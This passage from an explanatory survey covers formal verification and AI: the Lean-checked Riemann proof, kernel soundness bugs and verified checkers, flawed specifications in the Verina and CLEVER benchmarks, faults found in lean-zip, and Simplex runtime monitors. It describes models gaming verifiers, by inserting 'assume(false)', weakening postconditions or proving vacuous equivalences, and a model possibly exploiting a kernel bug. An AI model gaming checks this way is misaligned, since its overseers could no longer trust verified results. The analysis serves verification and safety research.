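The checks cover the Riemann Hypothesis and four other theorems, including the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to $\zeta$. The proof does not cover other kinds of L-function for which mathematicians conjecture the same statement, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out. The checks also do not apply to explanations of the proof in ordinary language, which mathematicians need if they want to use its ideas elsewhere.

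Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, again working with Claude, soon shortened the proof. The version they released on 25 November has 76,000 lines, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Reading it at a minute per line would take about eight months. They also wrote a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has explained the main argument in 15 steps, and two other projects have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on these two long accounts, and no person had fully reviewed either by about the start of December.

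*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and some easier deductions. The estimate limits how large a weighted sum over the primes can become, on ranges that start arbitrarily far out. A zero with real part above $\tfrac12$ would push the sum past this limit, so no such zero exists. Nontrivial zeros off the line with real part $\tfrac12$ come in pairs that mirror each other across it, so there are none on the other side either. Kernels have checked the deductions separately, with the estimate as an assumption. They have also accepted the estimate as part of the whole proof, but people are still working through it. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that explicitly leaves the arithmetic bound unproved.

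On 29 November, Axiom announced an extension to further functions. The extension's code compiles but uses three extra axioms, which stand for theorems from the literature. Until someone confirms that the axioms match those theorems, the kernel's acceptance only shows that the result holds if all three axioms are true.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers \$1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are also reading a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

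### Bugs in the kernels

Lean can prove anything from a single contradiction, such as $0 = 1$, so one bug in the kernel could let through a false proof of any theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who helps develop Lean, writes that for years people found very few bugs of this kind. In 2026, AI models became good at finding them. People using Claude found bugs in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) had already mentioned periodic reports of such bugs in Rocq and blamed them on the kernel's many interacting features.

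Two bugs in Lean came to light within a week in July. The first, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, let a malicious program trick the kernel if both ran in the same process. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes this as no new danger, because such a program could already cheat in more direct ways.

The second case was more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

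Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the false proof relied on two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on part of an unusual kind of definition. The old version of Bailey's nanoda made that check but had a gap elsewhere, and the proof used an expression that triggered both bugs. Nanoda's bug was fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, and de Moura and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after that report. Checking the proof in a separate process would not have been enough, because the Lean bug could be exploited even with Lean's recommended comparison tool, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

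A model that keeps searching for anything the kernel accepts might find a bug before it finds a proof. Breitner calls this concern theoretical so far, since he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Kumar thinks the two bugs were found so close together by coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

The case also raised doubts about the value of a second checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that systems like Lean put too much into their kernels, and says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used a cybersecurity model to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, although the mistakes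 were found by a deliberate search and not through a false proof that people had believed.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the fault was in a built-in function, not in Lean's kernel. Lean has an option to run compiled code and accept its result as evidence, and the compiled function gave a different result than its definition required. A proof that uses this option depends on an extra axiom, which appears in the proof's list of axioms. The bug affected Lean 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, but that proof depends on only the three standard axioms, so it cannot have used this bug.

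### Checkers that come with a proof

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends separating each proof from the code that produced it. Lean writes the finished terms to an export file, which contains nothing that can run. Checkers then read this file, and a tool compares the theorem with a trusted statement. The export file for the Riemann proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. Exporting the proof does not protect against some kernel bugs, as the reference's release notes warn, so the procedure also needs checkers other than the official kernel.

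The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs 36 proof checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and nanoda reject all 97 invalid proofs, but several other checkers accept at least one, so adding more checkers does not necessarily make a result more reliable. Good test results are also limited evidence that a checker is correct because, as Carneiro points out, kernel bugs generally occur where the developer did not consider the possibility of an error.

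A mathematical proof about the checker avoids this problem. In July, Breitner began work on a checker that would justify every step of every run in a simpler logical system. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use. His next checker, con-leche, instead relies on one proof, made in advance, that covers all runs.

Con-leche's soundness proof interprets each type as a set and each term as a member of its type's set, and it shows that everything con-leche accepts has such an interpretation. A false statement becomes the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one, because that proof would have to be a member of a set with no members. The soundness proof covers programming mistakes in the checking algorithm as well as flaws in Lean's logic. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche needs about 31%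 fewer instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib.

A correct algorithm can still give a wrong answer if there is a bug in the compiler that turns it into machine code or in the library that handles large numbers. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche from Lean into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug that affects one of the two checkers is unlikely to affect the other in the same way.

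Carneiro has been working for several years on a similar proof for lean4lean. His checker follows the official kernel closely and had the same bug in July, in a part that the proof did not yet cover. De Moura expects that completing the proof would have revealed the bug.

### What still has to be trusted

Claude wrote most of the Riemann proof. Under Breitner's close supervision, it also wrote con-leche and a proof that con-leche is sound, which Lean's official kernel then checked. Sutherland also used Claude Code to run his checks. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that using one computer to check another's work sounds circular.

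Claude helped write con-leche, but people don't have to trust Claude to believe the soundness proof, because it is a Lean proof that a kernel accepts. They do need to read the theorem it proves to make sure that "sound" means what they think it means.

Relying on the official kernel to check con-leche's soundness proof is a real weakness. If that kernel has an undiscovered bug, the proof could be wrong, and con-leche would be no better than an unverified checker. But a false proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would still have to get past con-leche's code, nanoda and the other checkers. The Arena's test files also include one named con-leche, which is apparently the checker's own code and proof. Nanoda accepts this file, so the soundness proof probably doesn't depend on the official kernel alone.

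Some assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Con-leche's soundness proof assumes that a set theory stronger than the standard one is consistent. Nobody has found a contradiction in either theory.

For the Riemann proof, the trusted base now consists of this assumption, Mathlib's definitions, and the compilers, export tools and hardware used for the checks. If Mathlib defined the zeta function wrongly, all the checkers would accept a proof about the wrong function, because they all take their definitions from Mathlib. Understanding AI leaves out this possibility when it writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. The Collatz case also shows that the checkers' failures are not independent, since someone can build a false proof to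 fit separate bugs in two checkers.

### Papers with and without Lean code

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a language model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena reports three retractions so far, all of papers without Lean code and all because of a sign error. Lean's kernel would normally catch a wrong sign, because the next step of the proof would fail. But the retractions are weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. If Lean made no difference, there would still be about a one-in-six chance that all three retracted papers had no Lean code, and a single mistake may have caused all three retractions.

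Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, and Buzzard thinks the company published some of the code unfinished. He has no reason to expect that the remaining proofs will fail, but by mid-November nobody had systematically checked all of them against his four questions. A kernel can check a proof's validity in minutes or hours, but a mathematician still has to read each statement to see whether it matches the one in the paper.

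## Stating what counts as a correct output

People need to read the formal specification in a software proof, just as they need to read the statement of a Lean theorem, because a verifier checks only whether the program meets the specification, not whether the specification describes what users want. Language models can now often prove that code meets a given specification, but writing one that captures the intention is a separate skill, and even the experts who write specifications for standard test sets make many mistakes.

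### Weak and empty specifications

The requirement that a sorted list be in order lets through not only the program that prints zeros but also one that always returns an empty list, since a list with no items has no two items out of order. Fixing this specification takes more care than it seems to:

1. Suppose the specification adds that every item in the output must also occur in the input. The empty list still passes.
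2. Suppose it also adds that every item in the input must occur in the output. This rules out the empty list, but a program can now turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and lose an item.
3. Suppose it instead requires each value to occur equally often in both lists. Now only a correctly sorted list passes.

For an input $x$ and an output $y$ of length $m$, the full specification is

$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_m \quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{count}(v, y) = \operatorname{count}(v, x) \text{ for every value } v.$$

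The specification for sorting numbers still allows a program that takes a year to sort ten of them. A similar specification for sorting customer orders by date doesn't determine which of two orders from the same day comes first, and whether that matters depends on the user.

Most specifications consist of a *precondition*, which limits the inputs, and a *postcondition*, which relates the output to the input. An impossible precondition makes every program correct. Suppose an insulin pump should sound an alarm when a glucose reading $g$ is below 4 or above 15, and an engineer writes "and" where "or" was meant:

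$$(g < 4 \text{ and } g > 15) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the alarm sounds}.$$

Suppose a specification requires a pump to sound its alarm whenever a reading is both below 4 and above 15. No reading can be both, so a pump that never sounds its alarm meets the specification. The proof assumes such a reading and derives a contradiction, from which anything follows, including that the alarm sounds. A sound verifier correctly accepts this proof. Logicians call such a claim *vacuously* true. An easy precaution is to ask for one input that meets the precondition, which would reveal the problem here because no such input exists.

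Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot in a large proof. In *Lean*, a talk on the proof assistant, De Moura (2026) mentions an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification of Rabia, a protocol that keeps several computers in agreement. The inconsistency had gone unnoticed across two separate tools until a third, Veil, found it.

### Proving code against a given specification

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean having a language model write code together with a proof that the code meets a formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in the languages Dafny, Verus (for Rust programs) and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does most of the proof work and the programmer adds hints. Lean needs a more explicit proof.

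One task is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of digits. The precondition requires both lists to contain only 0s and 1s. The postcondition requires the same of the output, and requires its value to equal the sum of the two inputs. The model has to write both the function and the proof that it meets this specification. On most tasks, each of nine models had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages between them.

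| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The paper's abstract reports the figures in the last column, but the middle column is more relevant to someone who uses a single model. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean did worst because models had learned it mostly from mathematics. Verus programs use fixed-size numbers that can overflow, which adds to the work of verifying them.

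The researchers also blocked two ways for models to cheat. A model could insert the command "assume(false)", which makes the verifier accept a contradiction as true, or replace a postcondition with one that is always true. The researchers then inspected five random successes for each language and source of tasks. They judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language, so roughly a quarter of these successes solved a different problem from the intended one. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) later retested models on three of the nine Lean task sets and left out the other six because of their specifications.

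Verina, another benchmark, has 189 programming tasks in Lean, with separate scores for code, specifications and proofs. In the original test (Ye, Yan and colleagues, *VERINA*, 2025), OpenAI's o3 was the best general-purpose model tried. It wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks, a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong for 52.3%, and a valid proof for only 4.9%.

Proofs improved quickly after that. In December 2025, the AI company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had settled 183 of the 189 tasks. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) reports that the system proved 160 statements and disproved the other 23 by finding counterexamples. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence, a competitor, claimed a score of 100% and said that the benchmark's authors had confirmed it. If Harmonic's counterexamples are right, that score must either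 count disproofs as successes or refer to a corrected set of tasks.

Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, also report settling all 189 tasks, explicitly counting disproofs. Most of them work at Amazon, and their system uses an ordinary commercial model, Anthropic's Fable 5, with no extra training. The system divides a hard proof among many copies of the model, sometimes more than 300. They did not test the model without this arrangement, so it is unclear how much it helps.

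In a harder test, agents wrote Rust solutions to competition problems, a tool translated the programs into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about them. Each proof had to show that no number overflows and no array access fails, even when the mathematics was simple. With 30 minutes per statement, the system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000, ranging from 66.7% for easy problems to 37.6% for hard ones. It left nearly all the others undecided, so some of those may be false.

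### Writing a faithful specification

Most of these scores measure how well a model proves that code meets a specification it is given. *P$^{3}$* (2026) lists eight benchmarks for verified code, and only two of them, Verina and CLEVER, require the model to write the specification.

The 23 disproofs on Verina give reason to doubt the supplied specifications. At least two researchers had reviewed each task, and the reference programs and specifications had passed all their tests, yet in 12% of the tasks the reference program apparently did not meet the reference specification. A counterexample shows that the program and specification disagree, but it does not show which is wrong.

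CLEVER contains 161 small programming problems, each with a description in ordinary language and a human-written specification in Lean. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had three AI agents work through all the problems and found arguable errors in 80 of the reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed these findings and accepted all of them.

Many of the errors are slips in logic rather than misunderstandings of the problem. In 15 cases, the specification used "$P$ and $Q$" instead of "if $P$, then $Q$". Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, provided the list is not empty. A careless author might write that the list is not empty *and* the result is its largest number. No program can meet this specification, because it is false for an empty list whatever the function returns. Two other tasks depended on unsolved problems in mathematics,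 one of them the Collatz conjecture.

An error like this is at least noticeable, because proofs fail. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs with valid proofs for 104 of the 161 reference specifications, and 34 of those 104 were flawed. Some of the 34 programs may still do what the description asks, but their proofs are not good evidence that they do. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications.

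CLEVER scores a model's own specification by asking for a proof that it is equivalent to the reference. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two specifications, the theorem is

$$\text{for every program } f: \quad \big(\forall x\; P(f, x)\big) \;\Leftrightarrow\; \big(\forall x\; Q(f, x)\big).$$

If no program can meet either specification, $P$ or $Q$, then both sides of the equivalence are false for every program $f$, and the theorem is true even if $P$ concerns sorting and $Q$ concerns prime numbers. Claude proved two such empty equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately for each input, or asking for a working program that meets each one.

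The equivalence test also rejects reasonable specifications. A description that asks for the largest number in a list may not mention empty lists, so two careful people could handle them differently. Over several attempts, Claude wrote specifications that seemed valid for 159 of the 161 problems but proved only 67 equivalent to the reference. The higher figure is probably closer to Claude's real ability, though it relies mainly on Claude's own judgement of its specifications. The researchers inspected those judgements, but the CLEVER team confirmed only the verdicts on the benchmark itself.

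One way to catch a bad specification before anyone relies on it is to test it, as Verina does. If positions are counted from zero, removing the item at position 2 from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gives 1, 2, 4, 5. The specification should accept this answer and reject 1, 2, 4, which is too short. It should also reject 2, 2, 4, 5, in which an earlier item has changed, and 1, 2, 4, 4, in which a later one has. Each wrong answer tests a different clause, so a specification that is missing one of these clauses will accept a wrong answer.

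Another method is to try to disprove the specification as well as prove it. Ganguly and colleagues asked one agent for statements that should be true of a program and others that should be false, such as a bound that is off by one. A second agent then tried to prove or disprove each statement. If it disproves one that should be true, either the program or the statement is wrong. Using separate agents prevents the one writing the proofs from choosing easy statements.

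A simple, slow program can serve as the specification for a complicated, fast one. De Moura wrote three lines of code that apply a function to every item in a tree, and asked an AI model for a version better suited to large trees. The model wrote about 70 lines, including a proof that both versions always give the same result. The three lines are much easier for a person to check than the 70.

### Two faults in a verified library

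The compression library lean-zip is a good example of what a correct proof can leave out. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, built it with Claude Code between February and April 2026, in about 660 sessions according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). It reimplements zlib, a widely used C library, in Lean. De Moura announced that the new version was "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems is

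$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

for all data $d$ shorter than $2^{30}$ bytes (about a gigabyte) and every compression level $\ell$. This is a strong result. But a pair of programs that copied their input unchanged would also satisfy the equation, so the theorem does not show that the compressed data are smaller or that other software can read them. Lean-zip also passed a test suite and has other proofs about its compression method. More importantly, the theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed. An attacker can send a file that no compressor produced.

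In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported what happened when a Claude agent attacked the library. The post's author first removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not give up on hearing that the code was verified. Claude then used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs in the hope that it crashes. After about 105 million runs over some 19 hours, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own Lean code, but it had found two other faults:

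- **A missing specification.** The part of lean-zip that reads archive files had no theorems at all. It took the size of the compressed data from the file's header and tried to read that much, without comparing the number with the real size of the file. A file of only 156 bytes could claim to contain several exabytes and make the program run out of memory and crash.
- **A bug in the runtime.** Every compiled Lean program relies on a library written in C++, which allocates memory for it. To store $n$ bytes, this library asked for $24 + n$. If $n$ is $2^{64} - 1$, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then had room for 23 bytes and could write far more, which is a classic security hole.

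The title of the post is a little unfair, since the theorem about compression is still true. But lean-zip's users run the whole program, and a crash in an unverified part affects them just as much. Comparing the header with the file's real size would have stopped both malicious files, although the runtime bug would still have put other Lean programs at risk until someone fixed it.

The post compares the result with a 2011 study of C compilers by Xuejun Yang and colleagues. They found bugs in the unverified front end of the CompCert compiler, but none in its verified optimisation passes. Proofs seem to work very well on the code they cover, so the natural response is to cover more code. That is becoming easier. According to *CompCert4Lean* (2026), coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

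### Checking answers against a written policy

Companies often have written rules, such as a leave policy, that can serve as a specification for a chatbot's answers. In 2025, Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon described a system that translates such rules into logic. Amazon also sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks. The method has four steps:

1. Before the chatbot goes into use, a language model turns the policy into variables and logical rules. A person can review and correct them.
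2. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the question and the answer into the same variables. Facts from the question become premises, and the answer becomes a claim.
3. The system makes several such translations and checks whether they are logically equivalent. If they differ too much, it gives no verdict.
4. A solver checks whether the claim follows from the rules and premises, contradicts them, or does neither.

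Suppose a policy gives parental leave to full-time employees who have worked for at least 12 months, and to nobody else. An employee writes that she has worked for 14 months, and the chatbot replies that she qualifies. The solver can neither confirm nor refute this reply, because she hasn't said whether she works full time. If she had worked for only six months, the same reply would contradict the policy. Amazon's service has a separate verdict for premises or rules that contradict each other, because any answer follows logically from a contradiction.

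Bayless and colleagues report a soundness above 99%, meaning the system almost never certified a claim that did not follow from the policy. This is a measured rate, not a proof. Even if the solver's logic is perfect, the result depends on a language model's interpretation of the policy and the answer. If the model turns "at least 12 months" into "more than 12 months" and the reviewer misses the change, the system will reject correct answers about people who have worked for exactly a year.

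A customer also needs to know how many correct answers go undecided. Requiring several translations to agree makes false accepts rarer but leaves more answers undecided. The undecided share will depend heavily on how precisely the policy is written and how much detail users give, so a company should measure it on its own questions.

### Guarantees about effects on the world

Some researchers want to extend proofs from single programs and answers to the effects of AI systems in general. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that powerful AI should run only if it comes with a proof that it meets requirements people have set. Other AI systems could search for the proofs, and simple programs could check them. This approach is attractive because even an extremely intelligent system cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement.

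David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more detailed framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. If $\pi$ is the system's behaviour and $W$ is the world model, the verifier might establish that

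$$\Pr\nolimits_W(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \varepsilon.$$

For a network that controls part of an electricity grid, $W$ would describe how voltages respond to demand and switching, and "harm" could mean a voltage outside its permitted range. In 2024, ARIA, a British government research agency, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas and directed by Dalrymple. The original plan was to develop tools for writing world models and specifications, train AI to use them, and try the results in areas such as energy and supply chains.

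Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can describe the relevant part of the world in symbols accurately enough. Describing an electricity grid this way may be manageable, but the dangers that worry people most involve human bodies and societies. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of how it affects human cells, organs and immune systems, and biologists have nothing close to one. Even perfect equations would need data on the starting conditions, which nobody can measure.

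Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds only relative to the world model. They reply that a model can be useful without being exact, because it can include its own uncertainty and allow for a range of outcomes. A system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens in operation and switch to a safer mode when they disagree. A system with a limited job needs a model only of what is relevant to that job.

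These replies are convincing for grids, aircraft and other machines that engineers already model well, but much weaker for social harms. If an AI system could mislead voters, it isn't clear what the variables would be, and a model that allowed for every plausible human reaction would probably be too vague for proving anything useful. The errors in CLEVER are also discouraging, because its specifications covered functions of only a few lines and about half of them were wrong. Automatic checks could have caught many of those errors, but they can't detect that a specification omits a whole category of harm.

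In some cases, designers can specify a narrower rule instead of the harm itself, such as a maximum dose for an insulin pump. A DNA synthesis machine could make only sequences on an approved list. Proving that the machine follows this rule does not require a model of the human body. But people still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and the machine would reject harmless new sequences that researchers need.

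## Runtime monitors with a safe fallback

A DNA synthesis machine can reject a sequence and make nothing. A car at speed keeps moving even without a command, so a program that rejects a network's command must have a fallback command ready. It must also reject the network's command early enough for the fallback to prevent an accident.

### The Simplex architecture

The usual design for this is the *Simplex architecture*. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s, and he gave the best-known account in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has two controllers. The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe, so it can be a neural network. The *fallback controller* is simpler and may do the job badly, but somebody has proved that it keeps the system safe from suitable starting states. At regular intervals, the system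 goes through these steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. A *runtime monitor* reads the state of the system, such as its position and speed, and works out whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after one more interval under the advanced controller.
3. If so, the system carries out the advanced controller's command. If not, the fallback takes over.

Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

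*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting program. A fast but unproven program may rearrange a list only through a small verified component, which lets it move items but not add, remove or change them. The component then checks whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if time runs out, a slow, proven program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person did the sorting in its place.

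There is often no way to tell whether a command to a moving machine is correct. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make the system unstable and accept all others. Like the insulin pump's maximum dose, this rule only checks that a command stays within a limit.

Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex but is not a neural network. A second controller uses rules developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second one can stabilise.

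The fallback must also be able to run when the system needs it. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the fallback, that the fallback always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have assumed could occur. If the network crashes a computer it shares with the fallback, the fallback cannot run.

### Why the monitor must look ahead

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore has to step in while the system is still in the *recoverable set*,

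$$R = \{x : \text{if the fallback takes over in state } x,\ \text{the system stays safe from then on}\}.$$

A system that starts in $R$ and follows the fallback never leaves $R$. But the network can take it out of $R$ between two checks, so the monitor must confirm that the system will still be in $R$ at the next check, whatever the network does until then.

Suppose a car is moving at $v = 20$ metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor checks the car every $T = 0.1$ seconds. The network can make the car accelerate at up to $a = 2$ m/s², and the fallback brakes at $b = 6$ m/s² until the car stops. Stopping takes $v^2/2b$ metres, so the car is in $R$ if the gap $d$ is at least $400/12 \approx 33.3$ metres.

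A monitor that checked only the current state would let the network continue at a gap of 34 metres. If the network then accelerated for a tenth of a second, the gap would shrink to 32.0 metres and the speed would rise to 20.2 m/s, at which the car needs 34.0 metres to stop. Even with full braking, it would hit the obstacle at almost 5 m/s.

The correct test allows for the worst that can happen before the next check:

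$$d \;\ge\; \underbrace{vT + \tfrac12 aT^2}_{\text{distance until the next check}} + \underbrace{\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}}_{\text{braking distance after it}} = 2.01 + 34.00 \approx 36.0 \text{ metres}.$$

If the gap is smaller, the monitor brakes.

To prove that this prevents a collision, suppose the car is in $R$ at one check. There are two cases:

- **The test passes and the network drives.** Before the next check, the car covers at most $vT + \tfrac12 aT^2$ metres, so it cannot reach the obstacle. The remaining gap is at least $(v+aT)^2/2b$ and the speed is at most $v + aT$, so the car can still stop in time. It is in $R$ at the next check.
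- **The test fails and the car brakes.** After $t$ seconds of braking, its speed is $v - bt$. The gap was at least $v^2/2b$ and has shrunk by $vt - \tfrac12 bt^2$, so it is now at least $(v-bt)^2/2b$. That is exactly the distance the car still needs to stop, so it remains in $R$.

A car that starts in $R$ is therefore in $R$ at every later check, and the gap never falls below zero.

The proof holds whatever commands the network chooses, but it depends on several assumptions about everything else:

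- The car starts in $R$ and drives straight ahead.
- The obstacle stays where it is, and nothing appears in front of it. If the obstacle could drive towards the car, stopping would not prevent a crash.
- The measured gap and speed are correct, which is a strong assumption if they come from a camera.
- The car never accelerates faster than 2 m/s², even downhill.
- The brakes deliver 6 m/s² at once. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², a car that starts braking at 36 metres will hit the obstacle at 10.6 m/s.
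- The monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, and its code and hardware work.

Checking less often makes the monitor more cautious. With one check per second, it would have to brake at 61 metres.

### A machine-checked proof for any network

Researchers at NASA have proved a general version of this argument in PVS, a proof assistant. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, describes a rule with three conditions: the safety requirement $S$, the monitor's test $M$, and a condition $G$ from which the fallback can take over.

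1. At the start, $S$ is true, and so is $M$ or $G$.
2. Suppose the advanced controller starts in any safe state and runs under the monitor, with a fixed limit on the time between checks. Then $S$ stays true, and whenever $M$ fails, $G$ is true.
3. From any state where $G$ is true, the fallback keeps $S$ true for as long as it runs.

If all three conditions hold, the whole system always meets $S$. For the car, $S$ means the gap is not negative, $M$ is the 36-metre test and $G$ means the car is in $R$. The case where the network drives proves the second condition, and the braking case proves the third.

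Slagel and colleagues also worked through a braking example, assuming only that the unknown controller's acceleration stays below a fixed limit. While attempting the proof, they discovered how often the monitor had to check the vehicle. Engineers might easily have missed this requirement in testing, because it matters only when a check comes at the worst moment.

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a follow-up by Slagel, White and colleagues, adds rules for returning control to the network and applies them to three simple models of drones. In one model, a network flies the drone inside a circle. When the drone leaves the circle, the fallback turns it round and flies it back to the centre. The proof requires a warning ring around the circle at least as wide as the distance the drone can cover between checks plus twice its largest turning radius. For a drone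 with a top speed of 20 m/s, a check every half second and a turning rate of half a radian per second, the ring must be at least $10 + 2 \times 40 = 90$ metres wide.

One of the new rules is used to prove that the fallback can bring the system back to a state in which the network may resume, which is weaker than proving that it always will. All these results concern models, and the NASA researchers leave the difficulties of industrial use to others.

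### Checking a backup plan at every step

It can be hard to write a fallback for a complicated vehicle and prove that it works. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid that proof by checking a complete backup plan during operation:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. A backup planner, which can also be a neural network, proposes a sequence of commands. It begins with the network's command and should end in a situation that stays safe indefinitely.
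3. A checker simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe, the checker stores it, and the system carries out the first command.
4. If the sequence is unsafe, or planning or checking takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the sequence it stored earlier.

For the car, a suitable sequence is to apply the network's acceleration for 0.1 seconds and then brake fully. The system always has a stored plan that is safe from its current state, so it remains safe even if both the network and the planner start producing bad outputs. The proof requires only a safe plan at the start and a sound checker. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the network keeps control throughout if it never gives a command that rules out recovery, the planner always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the checker never rejects a safe plan.

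They tested the method on simulated F-16 fighter aircraft that started around a circle and flew towards the opposite side, on course to meet in the middle. The backup planner used the networks from the early ACAS Xu prototype, the drone system that Bak and Tran showed to be unsafe. That prototype was designed for two aircraft, so a group is an especially hard test. The checker required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

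| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with ACAS Xu networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on much longer detours. Here the checker improved performance as well as safety, because it intervened only when a direct route would have brought two aircraft too close. In the largest test, the 15 aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern without being programmed to do so.

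These are single simulated encounters, and the checker's predictions did not allow for wind or sensor errors. A separation of 1,500.5 feet leaves almost no margin for either. In a separate simulation with seven ground robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for small errors by calculating every position each robot could reach. The calculation took only about two milliseconds, but the robots' motion is far simpler than an aircraft's.

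Speed could also be a problem. On a laptop, the flight model ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Simulating one minute of flight for 15 aircraft would therefore take about 16 seconds on a single processor, but the system has to decide every two seconds. Splitting the work among 15 processors would probably bring the time under that limit. If a check still finished late, the system would remain safe because it would use its stored plan.

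### Changing a command as little as possible

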